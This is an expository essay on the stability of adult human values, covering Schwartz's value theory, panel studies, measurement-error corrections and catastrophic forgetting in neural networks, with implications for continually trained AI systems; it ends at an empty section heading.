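# How adult values stay stable while the brain keeps changing, and what that implies for continually trained AI

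## What values, plasticity and frozen weights mean

Adult values are the broad priorities, such as security, independence or concern for others, that guide how adults judge and choose actions. They tend to change slowly. A woman of sixty usually ranks them much as she did at forty, although the connections between her brain cells, which store what she has learned, have changed every day in between. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how values stay stable through these changes. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers must decide whether a system should keep learning after its release. Developers of most language models fix the internal numbers that govern a model's behaviour before anyone uses it, but some researchers are working on systems whose numbers keep changing during use. Which design would come closer to human stability depends partly on how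 values, learning and stability are defined.

### Values and attitudes

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the scale that the European Social Survey, a recurring survey of public opinion across Europe, uses to measure values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. An attitude is narrower: it is an evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy or a group. Someone who values security highly may for that reason have a favorable attitude toward a larger police budget. Applied to an AI system, "value" means a disposition that guides its conduct in the same way, such as a standing tendency to tell users the truth. Schwartz also describes human values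 as closely linked to feeling, but using the word for software does not imply such a link.

Schwartz's theory names ten values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is care for the welfare of people one meets often, while universalism extends concern to all people and to nature. Achievement is personal success by the standards of one's society. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement sits across from benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Most choices involve several values at once. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition and conformity at some expense to hedonism and self-direction. People's choices therefore depend on how they rank the values, and that ranking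 has to persist for their values to count as stable.

To find how a person ranks their values, researchers show them short portraits ("Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people.") and ask how much they resemble each one, on a six-step scale. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so analysts correct each answer for the person's average. Repeating the survey years later lets researchers measure stability in two ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's positions at the two dates. It is high for tradition, for example, if the people who cared most about it at the first date still care most at the second. Mean-level change is the change in the group's average. If everyone in a group grew more attached to tradition by the same amount, the average would rise but the correlation would still be 1.

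Confusing values with attitudes can distort either figure. Schwartz describes work by Clarke and colleagues on a four-item battery about national goals that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists". When they replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Such items can make a change in the economy look like a change in values.

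### Why a stable answer is not stable conduct

Schwartz acknowledges that self-reports might be lip-service. He replies that voting, choice of occupation, consumer purchases and other behaviours go with people's stated values in the expected way, and he cites evidence from Finland and Israel that the wish to look good does not distort the answers. The links are real but small. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) looked at earlier studies of specific moral acts and found correlations no higher than 0.2 to 0.3. Squared, these correlations account for four to nine per cent of the differences between people. In their own three studies, which covered voluntary work and compliance with COVID-19 rules, general moral values were again poor predictors, though values worded for the particular context did somewhat better.

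Even these figures may overstate the link between values and behaviour, since much of the behaviour was self-reported. According to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, stated values match what people say they do more closely than what they do or what others see them do, because people like to appear consistent.

Van den Berg and colleagues explain the gap by the steps between a value and an act. A person has to notice that the value applies, judge which action it favours, form the intention and carry it out, and circumstances can interfere at each step. They imagine a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty and refuses to rush a friend's permit through. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would almost certainly choose his friend, though his values need not have changed. By the same reasoning,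 we cannot infer much of a person's behaviour from identical questionnaire answers twenty years apart, and steady behaviour may owe as much to a steady job and marriage as to steady values. Values can still matter when they are only weakly linked to single acts. Each act has many influences, but the effects of a priority that changes only a few decisions in a hundred can add up over a life.

### How brains and networks learn

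A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. When activity on both sides coincides in the right way, the connection can strengthen, so the same signal has a larger effect next time. Often the dendritic spine, the small protrusion that carries the synapse on the receiving side, visibly grows. Other patterns of activity weaken the connection, and whole synapses appear and vanish at rates that neuroscientists have measured in living animals. All these changes are called synaptic plasticity.

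An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news publication Transformer, the weights start out random and training adjusts them step by step until the network produces useful output. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do and the character it presents.

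Brains and artificial neural networks differ in many ways, and nobody has shown that the brain uses the training procedure common in AI. But both have the problem that new learning changes the parts that store earlier learning.

A tiny invented network shows what can go wrong. It advises customers in a shop by giving each product a score between 0 (advise against) and 1 (recommend warmly). The score is the sum of two weights, one that counts whenever a customer wants to buy and one that counts only if the product has a known fault. Earlier training left them at 0.5 and −0.5. A sound product gets a lukewarm 0.5, and a faulty one gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the program steers people away from faulty goods. That candour is the value to keep. The new skill is selling, which means that sound products should score 1. The usual training rule is

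change in weight = step size × (target − output) × input on that connection.

Suppose the developer now trains the program only on products without faults. The input to the fault connection is always 0, so its weight stays at −0.5, while the other weight rises from 0.5 to 1. The program now sells these products well, but it also gives faulty products a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a lukewarm recommendation, although none of the new training examples mentioned a fault. Freezing both weights would have kept the program candid about faults, but it would also have stopped it from learning to sell well.

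### The stability–plasticity dilemma

A learner that takes in new things easily risks losing what it already knows, but protecting the old knowledge makes new learning harder. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, and they call abrupt, severe loss of old learning catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made the problem widely known. They trained a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then on the 17 equivalent sums for two. Within five trials of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first also forget some of the first, but gradually.

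The collapse happens because training on the new task alone moves the weights towards whatever suits that task, and nothing in the procedure pulls them back. The network has enough capacity for both tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that the same network can master both if examples of the two alternate during training. Likewise, if sound and faulty goods alternate in the shop program's training, its weights settle at 1 and −1, which satisfies both demands.

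How much a network forgets also depends on its design. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) reports a differently built network that learned the ones and then the twos, for 2,000 steps each, while its error on both sets kept falling. Those two tasks are closely related, so practice at one may help with the other, whereas selling and candour sometimes conflict. Networks can also retain more than a test suggests. French notes that networks that had apparently lost a task often relearned it very quickly.

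The opposite failure is entrenchment. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, treat it and catastrophic forgetting as two ends of one continuum. Adults process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later, and some simple networks show a similar advantage for whatever they learned first. One proposed cause is that training corrections shrink as a unit's output nears its upper or lower limit, so a well-learned response becomes hard to change even when it is wrong. In the paper's simulations, catastrophic forgetting was much milder once early patterns had become entrenched. Simulations of word learning cannot establish that adult values are stable because they were learned early. Artificial networks can also suffer loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn anything new after long training, but this is not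 a good way to give them a stable character.

Most accounts of how brains escape the dilemma draw on three processes. Consolidation makes new memories last, through changes within synapses over hours and across brain regions over weeks or longer. Metaplasticity alters how easily a synapse can change, depending on its history. Replay reactivates past experience, in a sleeping or resting brain or in a network that retrains on stored examples. Engineers have borrowed all three and also use mathematical penalties that keep important weights near their old values. Some neuroscientists also propose reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it changeable until it stabilises again, so settled learning could be revised.

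Part of the protection may come from outside the learner. Alternating examples preserved the shop program's candour, and a person who regularly faces situations that call for candour gets something similar from her own life. She may even create those conditions herself, through niche picking (choosing surroundings that suit her dispositions) or selective exposure (preferring information that agrees with what she already believes).

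### From frozen weights to continual training

AI designs differ in how much experience they carry forward. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish a fully frozen system from three levels of learning after release. A fully frozen system has frozen weights, or parameters that do not change while it is in use. It also carries nothing over from one request to the next, so it responds to the thousandth request as it would have if that request had come first.

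At the next level, a model learns within a session while its weights stay fixed. Its input includes the conversation so far, so a correction in the second message can shape the reply to the tenth. The effect disappears when the session ends.

A system with external memory keeps what it learns by writing notes, rules or records to a store and reading them in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents built on language models run on frozen weights because continual updating is costly and complex, so they can adapt only through their input, including anything fetched from memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent running on Mistral Large stored verdicts on its work and later corrections, and reached 2.6 times the success rate of a baseline with a fixed document store, with no change to its weights. Memory can also spread a lesson to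 tasks where it doesn't belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent whose rule for one kind of program repair may end up, through shared memory, in its instructions for other kinds.

On the last rung, the weights themselves change after release, which is called continual training. Many authors call it "continual learning", but that term often covers external memory as well. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training a model on one new task after another erodes its general skills, its ability to follow instructions and its safety training, though some of the apparent loss is recoverable.

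Real systems combine these levels. Weights stay frozen only within a version, because developers keep revising deployed models and releasing successors.

### Substrate, values and conduct

Stability in a mind or model can refer to the substrate (the synapses or weights), the values stored in it, or the conduct they produce. Any one of these can change while another stays the same. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift when the set of neurons that responds to something gradually changes but behaviour does not. In a language model with external memory, a note from last week can change the model's conduct even though its weights are unchanged. In the civil servant's case, conduct varies with the situation while the values stay the same. Conduct can also continue after a value is lost. A man who has stopped caring about tradition may still attend the family's religious holidays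 for his mother's sake.

The shop program shows the difference between substrate and value more clearly. Training it only on sound goods changed one weight by 0.5 and damaged its candour. It began to recommend faulty goods even though the weight that penalised faults had not changed. Training it on alternating sound and faulty goods changed both weights by 0.5, twice the total change, but left its candour intact. The value depended on the relation between the weights, so preserving it required changing them together.

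Physical connections, stored values and conduct each have to be measured differently. A developer can compare two copies of a model number by number and confirm that no weight has changed, but no one can do the same for the synapses of a living person. Researchers can't observe stored values directly in people or models, so they infer them from questionnaires or from a model's answers to test prompts. Conduct can be observed directly, but only in situations that someone sets up or happens to witness.

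## Panel surveys of how stable adult values are

Judging whether an AI system's values are as stable as a person's requires a measure of how stable a person's values are. Such measures come mostly from panel surveys, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions again after months, years or decades. Much of the research on values and age instead uses cheaper surveys that compare people of different ages at a single date, which cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. If seventy-year-olds in a 2008 survey care less about pleasure than twenty-year-olds do, they may have come to care less as they aged, or people born in the 1930s may always have cared less.

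Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands from 2008 to 2020. The oldest generation rated hedonism lowest and the youngest rated it highest, but no generation's rating changed over the twelve years. The age difference therefore seems to lie between generations, although Schwartz had proposed earlier that hedonism declines as people get older.

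Comparing age groups can also suggest the wrong direction of change. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years. Older people put more weight than younger ones on conservation, Schwartz's umbrella term for security, conformity and tradition. But individuals' conservation scores fell during the three years, and fell faster among older people, according to the summary by Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*.

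Panels make it easier to separate the effects of ageing, generation and the events of the period, such as the financial crisis that began when the Dutch survey did. But no calculation can separate them fully, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

### Rank-order stability over three to twelve years

Schwartz groups the rest of his ten values into self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), self-enhancement (power and achievement), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and usually hedonism). Milfont and colleagues describe New Zealanders' priorities across the value groups as highly stable over three years, except that among women the rank-order stability of conservation values peaked at age 50 and then declined.

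Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave Schwartz's portrait questionnaire to 270 people aged 20 to 28, and again four and eight years later. The correlations for the ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so people's positions relative to one another seem to have become more stable as they approached or passed thirty. On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to them, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level.

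They also measured stability within each person by correlating the person's ranking of the ten values at one date with their ranking at the next. For three quarters of respondents, this correlation exceeded 0.45 over the first interval and 0.61 over the second.

The Dutch coefficients are lower. Leijen and colleagues used the LISS panel, which draws households from the Dutch population register and gives a computer to those without one. The correlation between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, averaged 0.53 across nine values. Between 2008 and 2020 it was 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. The average profile correlation over the twelve years was 0.61. Young adults were again the least settled:

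| Generation | Mean age in 2008 | People | Rank-order correlation, 2008–2020 | Profile correlation, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent (born 1925–1945) | 68 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 54 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Generation X (1965–1979) | 37 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Millennials (1980–1992) | 21 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Several things may explain the difference from Vecchione's figures. The Dutch interval was three times as long. The Dutch researchers also had to build their scales from Milton Rokeach's older list of value words, and they measured power and stimulation with one item each. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) reviewed 25 adult samples and found moderate to high rank-order stability, even through potentially life-changing transitions. The average changes were small and rarely matched what comparisons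 of age groups had suggested.

### Whether change stops in old age

Some political scientists hold that values settle in the formative years, before full adulthood. Both Dutch studies contradict a strict version of that claim, but they differ about later life. Leijen and colleagues found less change in each older generation and none in the oldest. On a seven-point scale, the importance people gave to stimulation fell by roughly half a point over twelve years among Millennials and by about a fifth of a point among Baby Boomers. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that change continued into late adulthood. People who joined the survey before fifty moved towards more socially focused values. After that, most values levelled off, but universalism kept rising in both sexes, as did hedonism in women.

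The two teams used the same panel, so their disagreement comes from how they used it. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who gave usable answers in 2008. Smallenbroek and Stanciu kept everyone aged 25 to 70 who had completed the value scales at least once, a total of 10,860 people observed three times on average. A larger sample can detect smaller changes, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu suggest this is why the rise in hedonism was statistically significant only in their study. That rise was tiny, at 0.008 of a standard deviation a year.

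The two studies also defined "old" differently. The oldest generation in the Leijen study averaged 68 at the start and reached 75 or more by the end, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu left out everyone over 70. Where the age ranges overlap, the results are more alike than the conclusions suggest. Baby Boomers in the Leijen study, mostly in their fifties at the start, also came to care more about security and universalism and less about stimulation.

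Other choices widened the gap between the two studies' findings. Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted "freedom" towards universalism, and Leijen and colleagues counted it towards self-direction, so their findings on universalism are not fully comparable. In Leijen and colleagues' model, most differences between age groups come from generation, while in Smallenbroek and Stanciu's most come from age. It is impossible to tell from the data which model is right, for the arithmetical reason given above.

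Smallenbroek and Stanciu find the agreement between the two sets of results reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate panels would be. Still, both analyses support the view that value change slows with age, and neither shows it clearly stopping before seventy. The evidence after seventy comes only from Leijen's 285 people, whose values may have changed too little to detect in so small a group.

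Their rank order may even have become less stable than that of Baby Boomers. Leijen and colleagues found a statistically insignificant dip in profile stability. They suggest that thoughts of death might rearrange people's priorities, or that cognitive decline might make answers less reliable. Personality research shows a similar pattern, with stability peaking in late adulthood and falling in old age. However, *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* points out that this pattern comes from comparing the retest correlations of different age groups, which again makes it hard to separate the effects of ageing from those of generation.

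### Longer panels and narrower values

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels, one covering 18 years and the other 26. The shorter one began in 1985 as a study of how young people felt about the threat of nuclear war. The West Berlin authorities barred the researchers from drawing a representative sample through schools, so they recruited through teachers, activists and private networks, which produced a highly educated group sympathetic to the peace movement. The analysis covers 242 participants, who rated ten values every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46.

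Correlations between consecutive surveys ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Over the whole period, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, even in this group of activists. Self-transcendence rose and self-enhancement fell, each by about 0.2. Openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years, then returned to 4.76 by the end. A three-year panel of people in their early thirties would have shown only the decline, and one of people in their early forties would have shown only the recovery.

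The longer panel is the German Socio-Economic Panel, a representative survey whose members in this analysis averaged 21 in 1990. It asked about life goals, such as career success, having children and being there for others, instead of Schwartz's values. To check that the answers were comparable, Smallenbroek and colleagues had 1,027 other Germans complete both panels' questions and Schwartz's questionnaire. The items mostly grouped as his theory predicts, but one about owning a house mixed two kinds of value, so they dropped it. In this panel, too, conservation and self-transcendence rose with age and self-enhancement fell, but openness declined overall without recovering. All the values changed up to about age 40. Conservation and self-enhancement changed differently in people with and without a university-level education.

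Broad categories like these can hide change. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research by Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues, who analysed 80,814 people's answers to a twenty-item questionnaire on *TIME* magazine's website. Within conformity, older people cared more than younger ones about respect but less about behaving properly. Within benevolence, they cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping. Averaging the items cancels out these opposite trends. The four umbrella values accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in respondents' ages, while the twenty separate items accounted for about 12 per cent.

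Stable conformity scores in a panel could therefore hide two changes in opposite directions. But Gvirtz and colleagues compared different people at different ages, and their sample leaned towards young Americans. Only a panel survey that repeated the same narrow questions for years could show whether individuals change in this way.

### Correcting for measurement error

All the correlations so far understate the stability of the values themselves, because questionnaires are noisy. A respondent misreads an item, answers in a bad mood or clicks carelessly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.75, a quarter of the variation is noise. If the noise at one date has nothing to do with the noise at another, it cannot help the two sets of scores agree, and the standard formula follows:

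observed correlation = true stability × √(reliability at the first date × reliability at the second)

Suppose people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.60 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75 each time. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.75, gives a true stability of 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. If nobody's values had changed, the observed correlation would have been only 0.75.

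A reliability of 0.75 is realistic. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of that size between answers given six weeks apart, too short a time for most people's values to change much. Dividing the Dutch twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.75 gives an estimated true stability of 0.59. Leijen and colleagues report a different kind of reliability, based on how well a scale's items agree with one another on a single occasion. It averages 0.69 for their seven scales with more than one item, whose twelve-year correlations average 0.45. Using 0.69 instead of 0.75 raises the estimate to about 0.64.

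A different calculation gives a higher figure. In the Dutch panel, the correlation was 0.53 after one year (2008 to 2009) and also 0.53 after three years (2017 to 2020). If real change had lowered it to 0.53 in one year and continued at that pace, the correlation would have been close to zero after twelve years, but it was 0.44. Most of the one-year shortfall from a perfect correlation must therefore come from noise or from passing moods and circumstances. Dividing the twelve-year correlation by the one-year correlation (0.44 ÷ 0.53) removes whatever was lost in the first year and gives 0.83, an estimate of how stable the more lasting part of people's answers was over the remaining eleven years.

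The estimates differ partly because it is unclear what should count as noise. Someone who cares intensely about security for a few months after a burglary and then returns to normal has changed, but not in a way that matters for stability over decades. Estimating reliability from a one-year comparison removes most such episodes from the calculation, while estimating it from agreement among items on a single day does not. The same reliability also doesn't fit every study. Correcting Vecchione's later figure of 0.77 with a reliability of 0.75 would give a stability above 1, which is impossible.

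Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half of the variation in their data was between the same person's answers on different occasions. They describe this as value change, but some of it must be measurement error. When they allowed for each person's values to rise or fall at their own steady rate, those individual trends explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation. The equivalent figure among the German activists was 3 to 5.5 per cent.

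### Values and personality traits

Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, measured values and personality traits in the same American adults, 864 at the start and 574 at the fourth survey three years later. Personality traits are characteristic patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving, such as being sociable or conscientious. The eight value scales concerned self-interest versus the good of a wider community. Correlations between scores three years apart ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 for values and from 0.68 to 0.84 for traits. Values may appear less stable partly because most of their scales had four to six items, while the trait scales had about ten, and longer scales tend to be less noisy. Average scores changed slowly. Scores for unmitigated self-interest fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade, and at that rate a drop of one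 standard deviation would take about 52 years.

Correlations between people's earlier and later trait scores also fall over longer periods. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of 0.68 over the first three years of the course and 0.56 over all six. No panel has followed Schwartz values for 50 years, but Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) did so for traits in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*. They compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school and 50 years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Average levels shifted by half a standard deviation, mostly towards greater maturity. Depending on the trait, 20 to 60 per cent of people changed by more than noise could explain.

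These figures probably understate the stability of adult personality, because the first measurement was taken in adolescence, before most people's personalities have settled. They still show that traits are not fixed for life. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans expected traits to change less over a lifetime than nearly anything else on a list that included income and self-esteem. In eight panels with 166,971 members, average trait levels changed about as much as those other things, and often more. Saying that values are nearly as stable as personality therefore implies less stability than people might assume.

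Measured stability can depend as much on who rates a person as on the time between ratings. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) compared teachers' ratings of Scottish pupils at 14 with self-ratings from 174 of the same people at 77. The two sets of ratings were not significantly related. Damian and colleagues object that this may reflect the change of rater and the use of a single item for each trait more than any change in the pupils.

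### What self-reports can't show

Using the same rater at both dates can also make values look more stable than they are. People who think of themselves as generous may keep choosing the generous answers after their priorities have shifted, out of habit or a wish to appear consistent. If a flattering self-image lasts twelve years, it biases the answers at both dates and raises the observed correlation. The correction for measurement error then raises the correlation further, because it assumes that errors at the two dates are unrelated.

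Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, tested whether the stability of values depends on people rating themselves. They also had informants rate each person's values, and repeated the ratings three years later. The informants' ratings were no less stable than the self-ratings, both in how people ranked within the sample and in how values were ordered within each person. So the stability isn't only a matter of self-image, but it could partly reflect an informant's fixed impression. A husband who decided long ago that his wife is ambitious may not notice that she no longer cares about promotion.

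Neither kind of rating measures behavior. Panel correlations also don't show why people stay the same, for example whether it is because they choose surroundings that suit them.

### How stable "fairly stable" is

Adults' raw scores on a value correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.75 over one to four years, and at about 0.44 over twelve years in the one national panel that has measured it. Corrected for measurement noise, the twelve-year correlation is probably between 0.6 and 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation in that range means that seven or eight of every ten people who start in the upper half on a value are still there twelve years later, compared with five by chance. Group averages move slowly, by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation per decade for the Dutch adults as a whole, and faster among the young.

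Individuals vary far more than these averages suggest. Among the 1,599 Dutch respondents, half had a profile correlation above 0.70 over twelve years, but a quarter fell below 0.47, and a few almost reversed their order of priorities. Researchers have followed averages for longer than about twelve years, but they have not published comparable rank-order correlations for Schwartz's values over those periods. The nearest guide is the fifty-year correlation of 0.31 for personality traits, measured from adolescence. At that level, about six in ten people who started in the upper half would still be there fifty years later. The stability of values from early adulthood to old age probably lies between the twelve-year figure for values and the fifty-year figure for personality.

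## Panel tests of when attitudes settle

People's values seem to change more in their twenties than later, but the panels that measured them were too few and too short to show when or why the change slows. Political scientists and sociologists have more evidence about attitudes, because election studies and general social surveys have repeatedly asked the same people about parties, race and abortion. Attitudes respond more directly to events than values do, and *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* (Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle, 2014) cites earlier studies in which values were steadier than attitudes. Evidence on attitudes therefore probably overstates how much adults' values change.

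### Rival accounts of age and openness

According to the impressionable-years account, people form their basic outlook between about 18 and 25, when they first vote, work full time or serve in the military, and it hardens soon afterwards. According to the increasing-persistence account, attitudes become a little harder to change every year, with no turning point, because people accumulate relevant experiences and gather friends who see the world as they do. The lifelong-openness account holds that people stay at least somewhat changeable until they die. It describes the general level of openness, so it conflicts with the other two only in its strict form, in which age makes no difference.

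Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, describe two more accounts. One holds that childhood fixes people's fundamental outlook so firmly that adults of any age change little. The other, the life-stages account, predicts that people become more open again late in life, as friends die, roles change and the ability to argue back declines. Suppose that people aged 20, 45 and 75 all hear the same strong case against a party they support. The accounts predict different reactions:

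| Account | Aged 20 | Aged 45 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable years | Likely to change | Unlikely | As unlikely as at 45 |
| Increasing persistence | Likely to change | Less likely | Least likely |
| Lifelong openness (strict form) | May change | Equally likely | Equally likely |
| Life stages | Likely to change | Unlikely | More likely again |
| Childhood persistence | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

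### Election panels

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested the impressionable-years and increasing-persistence accounts on American election studies that had interviewed the same people repeatedly in 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980. They estimated how stable each age group's attitudes were after removing random error in the answers. Attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25 and more stable throughout the rest of life, as the impressionable-years account predicts. They also seemed less stable among the oldest people, but only because those people's answers contained more error. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) still singles out this study as evidence for the impressionable-years account.

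The election studies left out students in dormitories and people in the armed forces. Visser and Krosnick point out that if those young people resisted change more than others their age, omitting them exaggerated the difference between young and old.

A more basic difficulty is that a stable attitude may never have been challenged. Tyler and Schuller (1991) therefore asked people about both their attitudes and experiences that might have changed them. Young adults reported some of these experiences more often, but how good or bad an experience had been was most strongly linked to later attitudes among older respondents. Tyler and Schuller concluded that older adults were more open to change than the young, which fits the lifelong openness hypothesis better than the impressionable years hypothesis.

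Visser and Krosnick object that attitudes may have influenced experiences rather than the reverse. Someone who expects a bad experience may behave in ways that bring one about, or remember it as worse than it was. In their review of stability estimates, they also count the study as support for increasing persistence. Its data can seem to favour either account, depending on whether one looks at how much attitudes changed or how closely they followed experience.

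### What a third interview adds

Two interviews are not enough to tell whether a changed answer reflects a changed attitude or noise. Suppose answers to a question correlate at 0.6 between the first and second interviews, and again between the second and third. Under pure drift, each person moves from their current position, so the first answer affects the third only through the second, and the first and third correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If instead each person has a settled position and their answers scatter around it, those positions account for 60 per cent of the variation and noise for the other 40. Any two answers then share only the settled position, so the first and third also correlate at 0.6.

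Real drift and measurement noise can occur together. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75 and the underlying attitudes correlate at 0.8 between consecutive interviews, the observed correlation is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Between the first and third interviews it is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this logic into an equation:

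predicted third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The number φ is the share of the weight that falls on the second answer. If people have updated their views, the most recent answer is the better guide to the next one, and φ moves towards 1. If they fluctuate around a settled position, both earlier answers are equally informative, and φ is 0.5. The number β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third at all. The three cases above give these results:

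| Process | Correlation of neighbouring interviews | Correlation of first and third | φ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure drift | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Drift with noise | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Settled position with noise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed each of its panels three times over four years. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no evidence of updating on 75 questions, about 40 per cent.

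One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Its φ of 0.62 was higher than that of three quarters of the questions. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been fluctuating, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

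The true number is probably twice this count. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 were fluctuating, half of the 220 would also have repeated the new answer, for a total of 37 + 110 = 147. Even 37 people are only 1.6 per cent of the sample. The same correction would double the paper's other estimates, which are below 1 per cent for most questions and never above 5 per cent.

Noise in people's answers pulls φ towards 0.5, so the test is better at detecting change than at ruling it out. If half the variation in answers were noise and people's underlying attitudes correlated at 0.88 over two years, the equation would give a φ of 0.58, a typical value in this study. If drift continued at that pace, the underlying attitudes would correlate at only 0.46 after twelve years. Kiley and Vaisey accept that their method can only look for signs of updating, not show what share of people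 updated.

A φ of 0.5 does not imply firm conviction either, because people who make up an answer at each interview never settle on a new position and so show no updating. Answers to questions about racial stereotypes were so erratic that earlier answers predicted later ones poorly.

Age made less difference than the impressionable-years account implies. Of the 108 questions that showed some updating, only 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between younger and older people. Younger people updated more on 14 of these, and older people updated more on eight. On a few questions, including trust in other people and whether respondents called themselves liberal or conservative, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. But most questions about abortion, gender and race showed no updating even among 18-year-olds, the youngest respondents. People may have formed those views before adulthood,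 as the childhood account holds.

### Issues on which adults did change

Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed updating. During the study, leaders of the Democratic Party, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage, and some Republican leaders also began to support it. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted that such a prominent shift would change the views of adults of all ages. Opinion on legalising marijuana was also moving, but they found only weak updating there and infer that the change in opinion came mainly from young people with different views replacing older people.

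The method probably missed some of the change on both issues, because it detects lasting change only when some people move relative to others. If everyone had become more favourable by the same amount, the constant in the equation would have absorbed the shift and φ would not have risen.

For other questions with a high φ, something outside the respondent held a change in place. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see her again, and someone who buys a gun still has it at the next interview. Changes of party, which can involve a public registration, lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves. For some questions, the thing people were judging had changed. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, when a new president took office between the first two interviews, and 0.57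 in the 2010–2014 panel, when the same president was in office throughout.

Some of the changes involved attitudes closer to values in Schwartz's sense. People updated their views on whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, a choice close to the conflict between conformity and self-direction. Kiley and Vaisey knew of no public campaign or shift among leaders that could explain this, though they suggest that having children might. Lasting change became more common with age in views on whether ageing parents should live with their adult children and whether divorce laws are too lenient. People may care little about these subjects until they have to deal with them.

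### Longer panels and small changes

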